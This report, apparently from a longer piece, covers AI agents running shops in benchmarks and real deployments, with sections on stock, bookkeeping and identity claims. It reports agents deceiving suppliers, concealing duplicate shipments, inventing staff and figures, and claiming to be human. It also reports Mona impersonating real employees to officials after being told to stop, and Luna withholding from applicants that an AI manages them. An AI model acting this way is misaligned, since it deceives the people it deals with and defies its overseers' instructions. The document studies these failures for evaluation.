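| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 0 |
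| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 108 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 118 |

The lowest scores are a better guide to stock tracking than the averages, which can mislead. Gemini 1.5 Flash finished above $500 on average because of one good run, while its other four failed within days without a sale. Six of the nine models had at least one run with no sales. Some of the weaker models occasionally failed to place an order at all, so the delivery-date error does not account for every failure.

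The human's lowest score is higher than any model's, but the human played only once, while the models had five runs in which they could score badly. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in a repeat run, which is plausible for someone who would simply wait for a late parcel, but nobody tested it. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and lowest scores are identical, so its row may also come from a single run.

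### Vending-Bench 2 and the current scores

In Vending-Bench 2, the expected delivery date is even weaker evidence that goods have arrived than in the first version, because deliveries can be late or fail altogether. Agents have better tools for dealing with this, including a system for notes and reminders, so they can set a reminder to check the storage the day after an order is due. Andon Labs says it tells the agent in the system prompt that goods will appear in its storage inventory automatically when they arrive.

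Receiving goods is easier in the simulation than in a real shop because the simulated storage records deliveries automatically, while in a real storeroom someone has to open the boxes, count the contents and record anything missing or broken. A good score in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice a short delivery that nobody had counted.

Andon Labs also changed the scoring so that only the bank balance after a year counts. An agent that keeps ordering goods it already has in storage now lowers its score. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, compared with a limit of 2,000 in the first version, so an agent has more opportunities to lose track.

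The leading models now finish the year with a large profit. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in mid-November 2026, with $16,484, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report from a Chinese AI news outlet. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.3, an earlier but still recent model, lost almost all of its starting money, ending the year with an average of $35.

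Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the top score, held by Gemini 4 Carbon. The $844 in the older table came from a person playing the game, but the $63,000 is only an estimate.

The kind of collapse that ended the 2025 runs seems to have disappeared among the leading models. In the first benchmark, the models used their tools less over time, and on average all of them stopped selling before the end. The top models in Vending-Bench 2 use their tools at a steady rate all year. Andon Labs also gives a margin of about $1,074 either way for GPT-6 Astra's average, which is too small for any of its five runs to have made nothing.

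Smaller errors are harder to rule out from the final balance alone. Andon Labs says that models "misremember prices all the time", and there is no obvious reason they would remember quantities better. The same post, which is mainly about agents deceiving suppliers, contains one sign of careful counting. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of keeping quiet about duplicate shipments, which required it to notice when the same order arrived twice.

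Claude Fable 5.2 finished the year with $9,628, which ranked twelfth in November. GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked fourth in September with almost the same amount. 新智元, citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and remembered reading the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a set-up and that customer complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and had trouble keeping track of things. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of the low score.

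Fable 5.2's suspicions were partly correct, since the designers built supplier closures and refund demands into the simulation. In a real shop, the same suspicions could cost the business money, because an agent that mistakes a failed delivery for a test may not ask for a refund.

### Warehouses and many shelves

Several benchmarks published in 2026 test agents in larger shops, where stock is harder to track. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a number of them. RetailBench simulates a supermarket in which goods age, deliveries can be late and cash is limited. StoreBench and MerchantBench each cover a single online store, and in MerchantBench the results of decisions arrive after varying delays. E-Commerce Bench has up to four online stores that share stock and wait for customers' payments to clear. Business Arena covers a shop that sells across borders, and it attributes gains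 and losses to particular actions.

Most of these benchmarks score an agent mainly on how much money it makes, so the score reflects pricing and product choice as well as stock tracking. AutoVend does too, but it separately measures how full the shelves are, how often a machine is empty and how much stock is wasted.

An AutoVend agent runs 20 vending machines at factories, offices, housing blocks, shopping areas and campuses for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan and can choose from 1,372 products. Shi and colleagues based the demand on six months of sales records from a real vending company. The agent pays when it places an order, and the goods normally take three days to reach a shared warehouse. To put them on a shelf, the agent has to send someone to the machine, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day. Products expire after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired one brings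 a 1,000-yuan fine.

The final score is cash plus the cost of all unexpired goods, whether on a shelf, in the warehouse or in transit. An order in transit therefore counts at its full cost, although no customer can buy from it. An agent has to distinguish the goods it owns from the goods it can sell.

Shi and colleagues ran five models three times each and compared them with an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. The program bases its order quantities on recent sales, available stock and orders already on their way. The program ended with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs, averaging about 309,000, but the other four models never did. Their averages ranged from about 92,000 for Kimi K3 to 148,000 for GLM-5.3-Flash. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital.

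Some of the gap comes from choosing less profitable products, and some comes from failing to keep machines stocked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted only 0.16% of its goods, the lowest share of any model. Yet its machines were completely empty on about a quarter of machine-days, often while the products they needed were in the warehouse. Low waste can therefore mean that an agent is putting too little on the shelves.

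One of Kimi K3's runs included an error similar to the one from 2025. On day 170, the agent tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but had not checked whether they included the products it wanted. The simulator rejected all 49 of its requests. The agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which the Vending-Bench agents had failed to do.

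Another Kimi K3 run had the opposite problem. Between days 136 and 169, the agent ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times. The shop needed some of them, but others had not sold at all in that period. The agent ordered 80 more units of one unsold product when the warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units. Checking the warehouse and the sales record before each order would have caught this.

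Restocking too often also costs money. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone to a campus machine on day 125 and again on day 126 to add four units. The second visit cost 35 yuan, but the machine had earned 5.14 yuan in gross profit since the first.

GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an error and then repeated it. On day 163, it requested four allocations of a product, each of four units, when the warehouse had only three units left. After the simulator rejected the requests, the agent sent the three units to one site. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them in the same way, although AutoVend gives its agents a notebook that they can keep throughout the run.

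Shi and colleagues picked these cases from the logs as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common such errors are. All the runs also used the same simulated world. Shi and colleagues suggest testing next whether an explicit check of the shop's state helps. The simulator already makes one such check when it rejects a request for goods that are not there. In a real shop without that check, the worker at the machine might be the first to find out that the goods are missing.

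## Keeping track of cash, costs and debts

To know whether the shop is making money, the owner needs books that put a value on everything it has and everything it owes. A stock count only gives the number of cans in the machine. Agents running shops have often had the individual figures right and still misjudged the shop's overall finances, usually because they left out a debt or never looked up a cost.

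### What the books must hold

A small shop needs at least four figures.

| Figure | What it covers | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money in the bank and in the machine | Bank statement, cash count |
| Stock at cost | Unsold goods, at the price the shop paid | Physical count, supplier invoices |
| Owed to customers | Store credit, unpaid refunds, prepaid orders | Payment processor, order list, the agent's sent messages |
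| Owed to suppliers | Goods received but not yet paid for | Supplier invoices |

The shop's net worth is its cash and stock, plus what customers owe it, minus what it owes customers and suppliers. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts so that this equation always balances.

If the shop receives 60 cans on credit at $1.95 each, its stock rises by $117, its debt to the supplier rises by $117, and its net worth stays the same. When the shop sells a can for $3, cash rises by $3 and stock falls by $1.95, so net worth rises by $1.05. If the agent then promises the customer a refund, the shop owes $3 and its net worth falls by $3, even before it pays the money back.

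Debts to customers are the easiest to lose track of, because they often begin as a sentence in a chat. The agent's sent messages may be wrong about deliveries, but they are good evidence of these debts, because the agent makes a promise by sending it.

In the office shops, Andon Labs staff paid refunds by hand, so the agent could promise refunds but not issue them. Once, when customers were asking for refunds and staff had not responded for about half an hour, an agent acting as chief executive wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" in its reasoning. The published excerpt includes a task number, 442, but no customer or amount, both of which a list of unpaid refunds needs.

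Some promises commit a shop to paying an amount that isn't fixed in advance. In phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. A product engineer asked the shop to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, and Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price turned out higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference. At $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140, and the proposed terms set no upper limit. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

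Vending-Bench's measure of net worth leaves out debts. This makes sense in the simulation, where wholesalers charge the agent's account and customers never pay in advance. In a real shop, the same measure could miss a very large loss.

### The Happy Hour credits

A customer named Ben bought $50,000 of store credit during a "Happy Hour" promotion in which everything cost $1, and he paid for it out of the credit itself. The agent had first offered him $1,000 of credit for his $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. It raised the offer to $50,000 only after he asked it to "do the math correctly".

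In double entry, the transactions Andon Labs published look like this, with the credit at face value:

| Step | Cash | Ben owes the shop | The shop owes Ben | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben orders $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | $0 | +$1,000 | +$50,000 | −$49,000 |
| The agent takes the $1,000 from the new credit | $0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Ben's other orders use $13 of credit | $0 | $0 | −$13 | +$13 |
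| Total | $0 | $0 | +$48,987 | −$48,987 |

The first row contains the $49,000 loss that Andon Labs reports. The $13 in the last column is revenue before subtracting the cost of the goods. The agent's figure of $48,987 for Ben's remaining credit is correct. But the cash column stays at zero throughout, and Vending-Bench's measure of net worth would not have changed either, because it counts only cash and stock.

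Later, after someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an "urgent financial alert". It reported:

- a $1,000 cash injection from Ben;
- an account balance of about $1,001;
- costs of about $493,345 against $40 of revenue;
- a risk of bankruptcy "without Ben's investment".

The alert did not list the store credit as a debt. It also conflicts with the agent's earlier message to Ben. If Ben had paid $1,000 in cash, the agent should not have deducted it from his credit, which would have stayed at $49,987. The $48,987 balance and the cash injection cannot both be right, unless Ben made a separate payment that the published excerpts leave out.

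If the agent read the $1,001 balance from the bank account, the money was real, though it may not have come from Ben. If the agent got that figure by adding Ben's $1,000 itself, the shop had about $1. The bankruptcy warning makes the second explanation plausible, but only a bank statement could confirm it.

The $493,345 is also hard to interpret. The agent labelled it "cost of goods sold", which means the cost of goods that customers have already bought and received. A shop with $1,001 cannot have paid that much, so the figure was probably an estimate of what it would cost to fill the orders. One customer had asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added it to his order for $1. Even if Ben's $1,000 was real, it could not have saved the shop, because it would have covered only about 0.2% of the estimate.

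Andon Labs does not say which orders the estimate included, whether it covered Ben's credit, or which sales made up the $40. If the agent did not cancel Ben's credit when it cancelled orders from the promotion, the shop still owed him $48,987.

Checkout software could have prevented the original sale by refusing store credit as payment for more store credit, as many shops do with gift cards.

### Correct entries and wrong totals

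Anthropic published a message from Seymour Cash to Claudius that contains a smaller error. Cash listed a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. It correctly calculated that the shop had reached 17.7% of the target, but the gap was actually $12,350.80, so Cash's figure was $63.55 too low.

The gap would be right if revenue were $2,712.75. Cash may have taken the two figures from different times, with $63.55 of sales in between, or the model may have written the gap without calculating it. Anthropic does not comment on the error. The error is about 0.5% of the gap and would hardly change a decision, but an auditor can infer from it that at least one figure in the message is wrong or out of date. A program should do such subtractions and give the agent the result.

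The target was also weak because it measured revenue, not profit, and Cash was approving more refunds and store credits. Another of Cash's messages summed up one night's progress as "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents", of which at most the $527 belonged in the books.

Tests with business documents show the same kind of error on a larger scale. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the invoices, bank statements and contracts of made-up businesses. The models had to write the bookkeeping entries and then a balance sheet, which lists what a business owns and owes. A program added up each model's entries and checked whether they produced the correct balance sheet.

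DeepSeek Chat's entries did so in 47.3% of cases, but only 6.7% of its balance sheets were correct. The gap between these two rates was 26 to 31 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 had no such gap and had the highest share of correct balance sheets, at 46.5%. Most of these models are now old, but the test measures writing entries and writing balance sheets separately, while a single score would combine them.

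The gap shrank when a program did the adding. The program showed three of the models where their balance sheets did not match their own entries, without revealing the right answer, and let them revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

The same feedback made models worse at noticing when documents contradicted each other, in test cases where the right response was to report the conflict instead of producing a balance sheet. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on these cases fell by 52 percentage points and Qwen's by 17. Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 13, which could have been chance. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that showing a model a difference pushes it towards making the figures agree.

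Accountants call an entry made only to close a gap a "plug". Balanced books can contain plugs, so an auditor needs to see the document behind each correcting entry. The citation alone is not enough, because 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite carefully made almost no difference.

### Prices below cost

Claudius sold some metal cubes at a loss because it did not look up what they cost. The steepest drop in Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value in phase one came from buying a large number of cubes that Claudius then sold for less than it had paid.

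Buying stock should not by itself reduce a shop's net worth, because cash falls and stock rises by the same amount. Net worth falls when the shop sells goods below cost or commits to doing so. If a cube costs $100 and the agent has already promised it to a customer for $80, the books should show a $20 loss straight away. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated net value, so the chart may reflect such promised prices or may leave out some of the stock.

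Similarly, an owner who watches only the bank balance can't tell a good purchase from a bad one, because both make the balance fall. Telling them apart requires comparing each item's cost with its selling price.

The number of sales can also be misleading. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold more items on average than the human player but finished with $262 less. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to overly low prices.

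In phase two, Anthropic changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. Other changes probably helped too, but Anthropic did not test each change separately.

Showing the purchase cost helps only with goods the shop already has. For a special order, the agent still has to look up the cost before it quotes a price. The purchase cost may also leave out expenses such as delivery and the hourly fee for restocking. Some tungsten cubes became profitable in phase two, after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos on them itself. Anthropic does not say whether the shop paid for the machine. If the shop did not, the cubes' reported margins are higher than an independent shop could expect.

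Cash also set a minimum margin of 50% on every price, which means charging at least twice the cost. A program could enforce this at the checkout, provided the cost in the system is right.

### Closing the books month after month

To close the books, a bookkeeper records the month's transactions, compares them with the bank statement and other records, and corrects any differences. The closing balances become the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected error carries forward, and later errors can add to it.

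AccountingBench, published in July 2025 by the New York research group Penrose, tested whether models could keep the books of a real business. It used a year of financial data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and compared the models' balances with a certified public accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant after the first month, but later in the year the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

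The models sometimes put transactions in the wrong category or recorded them before understanding the source data. They struggled to undo these mistakes and eventually stopped trying. A good first month is therefore weak evidence that an agent can keep a shop's books for a year. This result comes from one company and from models now more than a year old.

Public Accountant also describes more encouraging results for models that work alongside accountants. In a study by Stanford and MIT researchers, accountants who used AI tools finished their monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality.

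*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and broader test, which the data company Mercor built with Ramp, a finance software company. Its 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting invoices, come from ten made-up companies, and accounting experts wrote the marking criteria. Claude Fable 5 did best in July 2026, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts, and on 58% of the tasks no model succeeded in any attempt.

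The scores are low partly because Mercor chose tasks that earlier leading models had done badly on. The benchmark does not show whether errors build up over a year, since each company's books stop at a single month-end.

The models' mistakes are more useful to a shop owner than the scores. In the study by Benchek and colleagues, 74 poor attempts by the three best models were classified by type of error, and none failed because of a tool. The models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly from them. In seven cases, a model worked out a correct figure and later dropped or contradicted it.

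In one published example, a law firm pays some costs on behalf of its clients. The model Muse Spark 1.1 compared two accounts of these costs, found $0.00 in both, and reported that they matched. But they matched because both left out $23,500 of lawyers' fees, which the firm had wrongly recorded as its own expenses. A shop's books could fail in the same way if the agent's notes and the list of debts both left out Ben's credit.

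Choosing the right account is also the main difficulty in *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which tests models on writing bookkeeping entries for cryptocurrency transactions. The best model averaged 77.43%. In the best of three attempts at each task, all of the quantities and 97.8% of the amounts were right, and most of the remaining errors were wrong accounts or missing lines. The Star reported that Luna listed toilet seat covers as merchandise, which is a similar error because the account was wrong even though the quantity may have been exact.

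Models can also calculate an initial figure correctly and then fail to use the updated balance in later steps, according to *RiskReason* (2026), a November test of financial reasoning. Two models with the same overall accuracy differed considerably on the longer tasks. A shop owner choosing a model should therefore check results on long tasks as well as the overall score.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes another simulation, in which a model runs a company's finances month by month and tries not to run out of cash. Its conversation history disappears after every month, so it can carry information forward only in its notes. It sees the five most recent notes automatically. The model must end each month by asking for funding, closing the books or doing nothing, so it can't raise money in a month when it closes the books. Real shops have a similar trade-off, since bookkeeping takes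 time and computing power that the agent could use for selling.

### Knowing how much money is left

An agent can also be wrong about its cash, the simplest figure in the books. Near the end of one Vending-Bench run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was "down to my last few dollars", although it had a tool for checking its bank balance. According to Backlund and Petersson, it still had about half of its starting $500, enough to pay the daily fee for about four months. It probably also had goods or uncollected cash worth nearly $200, because none of the model's five runs ended with a net worth below $439.20.

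The opposite error is to spend money the shop does not have. In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius in charge of a vending machine at *The Wall Street Journal*, with $1,000 and permission to place orders of up to $80. Reporters persuaded it to cut all prices to zero and to approve purchases including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. The business ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS. A limit on each order does not cap total spending, since thirteen orders of $80 would cost more than $1,000.

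Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told NBC News in April 2026 that earlier vending machine agents had not understood how close they were to bankruptcy and had kept buying. He said Luna had a better grasp of how much money it had. That is plausible because Luna runs on a newer model, but Petersson was talking about his own company's shop in the month it opened. PYMNTS, which reports the remark, does not mention anyone checking Luna's statements against its bank balance.

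Luna's view of the business was also unrealistic, even though it had the balance. In April it predicted that Andon Market would turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

The founders were right. A reporter from the news site SFGate visited the shop about five months after it opened and saw monitors showing its sales to the dollar. Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the article at length.

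The $40,000 fall averages about $8,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would run out around spring 2027, long before the three-year lease ends. But some of the spending went on one-time setup costs, and some may have gone on goods that are still on the shelves.

It is also unclear which costs come out of Luna's balance. Rent and two full-time wages in San Francisco could easily exceed $8,000 a month, and Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer, so the company may be paying some of these bills itself. The published balance also leaves out unpaid supplier bills and future rent due under the lease. Without this information, readers can tell that the shop is losing money but not how much.

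The cost of running the model may determine whether a small AI-run shop can make a profit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that Andon Café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the charge for the text Mona reads and writes equals or exceeds the café's revenue.

Careful bookkeeping adds to that charge. In the APEX-Accounting tests, which had a limit of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 cost $32.36 per task on average and Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25, and their scores were within four points of each other. A café with ten sales a day could not pay $32 for every reconciliation, so it would do better to leave the routine matching and adding to an ordinary program and use the model for differences the program cannot explain.

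## Saying who runs the shop: agents that claimed to be people

Customers, suppliers and officials need to know who is writing to them from a shop. An owner has to check records to verify most of what an agent says about cash or stock, but anyone can tell that a language model cannot carry a box. Even so, for part of two days in spring 2025, Claudius wrote as if it were a person. Later agents have made smaller false claims about themselves, and one wrote to a public authority in its colleagues' names.

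### 31 March and 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, the company that did all the shop's physical work. There was no such person. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius sent irritated replies and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

As the exchange continued overnight, Claudius wrote that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs in person. According to Anthropic, the agent then seemed to slip into playing a real human.

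The next morning, Claudius told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its email tool could not send real email, so the messages probably never reached the team.

Then Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting at which Anthropic security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. No such meeting took place, and nobody had played a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be human.

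Anthropic could follow these events in Claudius's messages and notes, and its staff knew that Claudius had invented Sarah and the meeting. But Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It also does not say how many messages were involved or whether any customer waited for a delivery.

The agent's own account doesn't help identify the cause, because the agent invented the April Fool story. The timing also doesn't prove that the story ended the episode. The employees may have stopped asking about the blazer, or the messages about Sarah and the contract may have dropped out of the context window, leaving less text that described Claudius as a person. The full log would show whether either happened before the agent returned to normal.

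### What the set-up may have contributed

The published part of the system prompt was inconsistent about what Claudius was. It called Claudius "a digital agent" but also "the owner of a vending machine", and gave it a name and a "home office". In the texts models learn from, an owner with a home office is nearly always a person, so a model writing in that role could easily mention signing a contract or wearing a tie.

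But the prompt had presumably said the same things for weeks before 31 March, so its wording could have made the episode more likely but doesn't explain why it began that afternoon. Developers could test the wording's effect by running many copies of the same simulated shop, half with "owner" in the prompt and half with "AI agent managing the shop", and counting how often the agents claim to be human. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

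The prompt may explain the mention of Sarah better than the claim about the blazer. The published part names a company and an email address but no individual at Andon Labs, so an agent naming the person responsible for restocking would have had to find a name elsewhere or make one up.

Another possible cause is the false information Claudius was given about its communication channel. Its instructions said email, but it discovered that it was using Slack. An agent that finds one of its instructions to be false has some reason to doubt the others, including the line that calls it a digital agent. This could have been the trigger only if Claudius made the discovery shortly before it mentioned Sarah, and Anthropic does not say when that was. The discovery might also lead an agent to doubt who its customers and wholesalers are, but it gives the agent no obvious reason to think that it has a body.

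Slack may have mattered in a simpler way, by giving the agent little evidence of who anyone was. In the office shops that Andon Labs described in August 2025, agents at first saw only the names of Slack users. Some people copied an employee's profile and talked an agent into reselling MacBooks for $5 each, although no order went out. If Claudius had the same connection, it could not easily have checked whether Andon Labs employed a Sarah. A staff list in the prompt or an employee lookup tool would have let it check.

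### One claim leading to another

The order of the claims suggests that some of them supported earlier ones. When the employee denied that Sarah existed, the claim about signing a contract let Claudius insist that it had real dealings with Andon Labs. Signing in person also implied that Claudius had a body, which it would need to make deliveries. Each claim stayed in the agent's history and made similar claims more likely.

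Other agents have defended made-up claims in a similar way. The GPT-5 agent with the imaginary purchasing script kept adding technical details when a staff member questioned it. In another exchange published by Andon Labs, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b said that a pricing and finance team set the shop's prices. No such team existed, but when the staff member asked for names, the agent gave four, each with a job title.

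Neither of those agents claimed to be a person, so defending an invention does not normally lead a model to claim it has a body. This explanation also doesn't cover the start of the episode, since nobody had challenged Claudius before it mentioned Sarah. It doesn't account well for the clothes either, because a promise to deliver the goods would have been enough and there is no sign that anyone had asked what the agent would wear.

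With no real address to copy, the model may have fallen back on a familiar one. The Simpsons' address, 742 Evergreen Terrace, is among the best-known in fiction. The employees could recognise it at once, whereas a made-up number on a real San Francisco street would have been harder to spot.

Anthropic links the agent's sudden suspicion of Andon Labs to its alignment researchers' finding that models can be too righteous and over-eager. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly in Vending-Bench, where it threatened a supplier that had delivered its goods. Neither comparison explains why the agent claimed to be human, because Haiku never said it had visited the supplier.

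### Research on character drift

A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, so it can write in the voice of many characters. Developers then train it to answer as one of them, a helpful AI assistant. Persona drift is a gradual movement away from that character during a conversation.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when the model LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. It also discusses a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, who argues that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character and that the model fills in the missing parts from patterns in its training. If that is right, a model could plausibly invent a blazer when its prompt gives a shopkeeper a name and an office but no appearance.

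The most detailed evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They had three openly available models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They averaged these numbers for each character, then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, that shows how close a model is to its assistant character at a given moment.

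They then changed the activations along this direction while the models answered questions such as "Who are you?" The prompts assigned the models jobs, like lawyer or debugger. Without this change, the models typically accepted the job but still said that they were AI. When Lu and colleagues shifted the activations away from the assistant, the models more often took on another identity. Qwen 3 32B, prompted as an economist, said that it was born in São Paulo. Prompted as a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

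This is the closest match to Claudius in the research. The job in the prompt stayed the same, but a change inside the model made an AI doing that job answer as a person with a life story. The result varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma 2 27B seldom took on human ones and more often used invented names for software or other nonhuman characters.

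In those tests the researchers caused the change themselves. To see whether it also happens on its own, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted much further in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical ones about AI.

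Most shop messages are more like the coding requests than the philosophical conversations, because a customer who asks for a drink or a price gives the agent a definite task. The study's results suggest that such messages should have kept Claudius in its assistant character, so they give no reason to expect an episode on 31 March. The results fit the next morning somewhat better. Questions about whether Claudius could wear clothes were about the model's own nature, and messages that pressed a model to reflect on itself were among those that caused drift. But Claudius had already announced the delivery before those questions came.

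The study may be more useful for explaining the recovery. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so a model's position depended more on what someone had just written than on its earlier position. If customers went back to asking about snacks, the agent could have returned to its usual character quickly. The same result makes it harder to explain why the episode lasted through the night, unless the messages Claudius received kept drawing it away from that character.

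The comparison is limited because Lu and colleagues did not test a Claude model. The models in their drift conversations also had no system prompt, whereas Claudius had instructions that called it an owner, along with tools, notes and weeks of history. A better test would replay the logged messages through Claude Sonnet 3.7 and measure its position on the axis before each reply. The study does not include such a test, although three of its five authors work at Anthropic, which has access to the model's activations.

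The same paper describes a possible remedy, activation capping, which stops the model's activations from moving too far from the assistant persona. In two of the models, it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, without reducing scores on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues did not test it on a shop agent. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, which a shop owner who rents a commercial model does not have.

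For phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools but added no new defences against possible failures. So even if no agent claimed to be a person in phase two, that would not show what had prevented such claims.

Confusion fits the Claudius episode better than the other explanations do. An agent trying to pass as a person would have little reason to report the matter to the security team. Anthropic also described the emails as a reaction to the identity confusion, which makes a deliberate pretence less likely. The promise to deliver might have pleased customers, though, which would fit a claim made for convenience.

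### Luna and the lease

In April 2026 Luna claimed to have signed Andon Market's lease. PYMNTS, drawing on NBC News, reports that this could not be true because the law required a human notary. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* cites Axel Backlund as saying that the two founders signed the lease.

Other statements by Luna give no sign that it thought it was human. When a job applicant asked in a video interview why Luna's camera was off, it answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face." In its post from the shop's second week, published by Andon Market, Luna wrote that it had no body and that Andon Labs had given it the lease. It also told Sherwood News that Andon Labs had built it and owned the store.

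The post and the lease claim may have come from Luna's separate models for writing and speech, which would explain why Luna described the lease correctly in one place and wrongly in another. As with the tea, the speech model may not have had access to the relevant document.

The simplest reading is that Luna exaggerated its part in a real event. Shop managers often say they signed a lease, and a model playing a manager could repeat the phrase without checking who had signed. The claim was also convenient because it made Luna look more independent than it was. PYMNTS does not give Luna's exact words, so it is unclear whether Luna meant that it had physically signed the lease or only that it had taken it on. The signature page would show who signed.

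Luna's job advertisements are better evidence of a deliberate choice. Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, and RetailWire quotes its reasoning that mentioning this in a listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna left the fact out rather than stating anything false, and the applicant who asked about the camera got a true answer. But applicants who did not ask could have gone through an interview without learning that an AI would be managing them. Andon Labs told the press that this was the kind of behaviour it needed to catch and prevent.

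### Mona's emails in employees' names

According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (May 2026), Mona, the agent at the café in Stockholm, wrote to the alcohol licensing department posing as an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After someone told it to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name.

This was impersonation, and very unlikely to be confusion about identity, because Mona's reasoning depended on the difference between its own name and a human one. Sarah and the members of the pricing team were not real people, but these names belonged to real employees. Officials might hold an employee responsible for an error in an email that person never wrote.

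The second occasion is harder to interpret. Mona may have lost the instruction when it dropped out of the context window, as Luna later lost its own attendance policy. It may instead have read the instruction as covering only the first colleague's name, or have ignored it while it was still in the context window. PYMNTS summarises a post by Andon Labs and does not quote the emails or the instruction. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor would need the exact wording of the instruction and the text in Mona's context window when it wrote the second email.

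The Claudius episode was stranger, but an owner is less likely to notice an agent impersonating a real employee. Anthropic's employees knew the promise about the blazer was false as soon as they saw it. An email about an alcohol licence, signed with an employee's name, looks normal both to the official who receives it and to an owner skimming the outbox. The problem may only surface when the licensing department calls that employee, who knows nothing about the email.

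Many official services in Sweden require applicants to prove their identity online with BankID, an electronic ID. Willison quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require it. The application included a sketch of the street, which Mona had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. Email has no comparable identity check, so recipients can usually judge who sent a message only by the address and signature.

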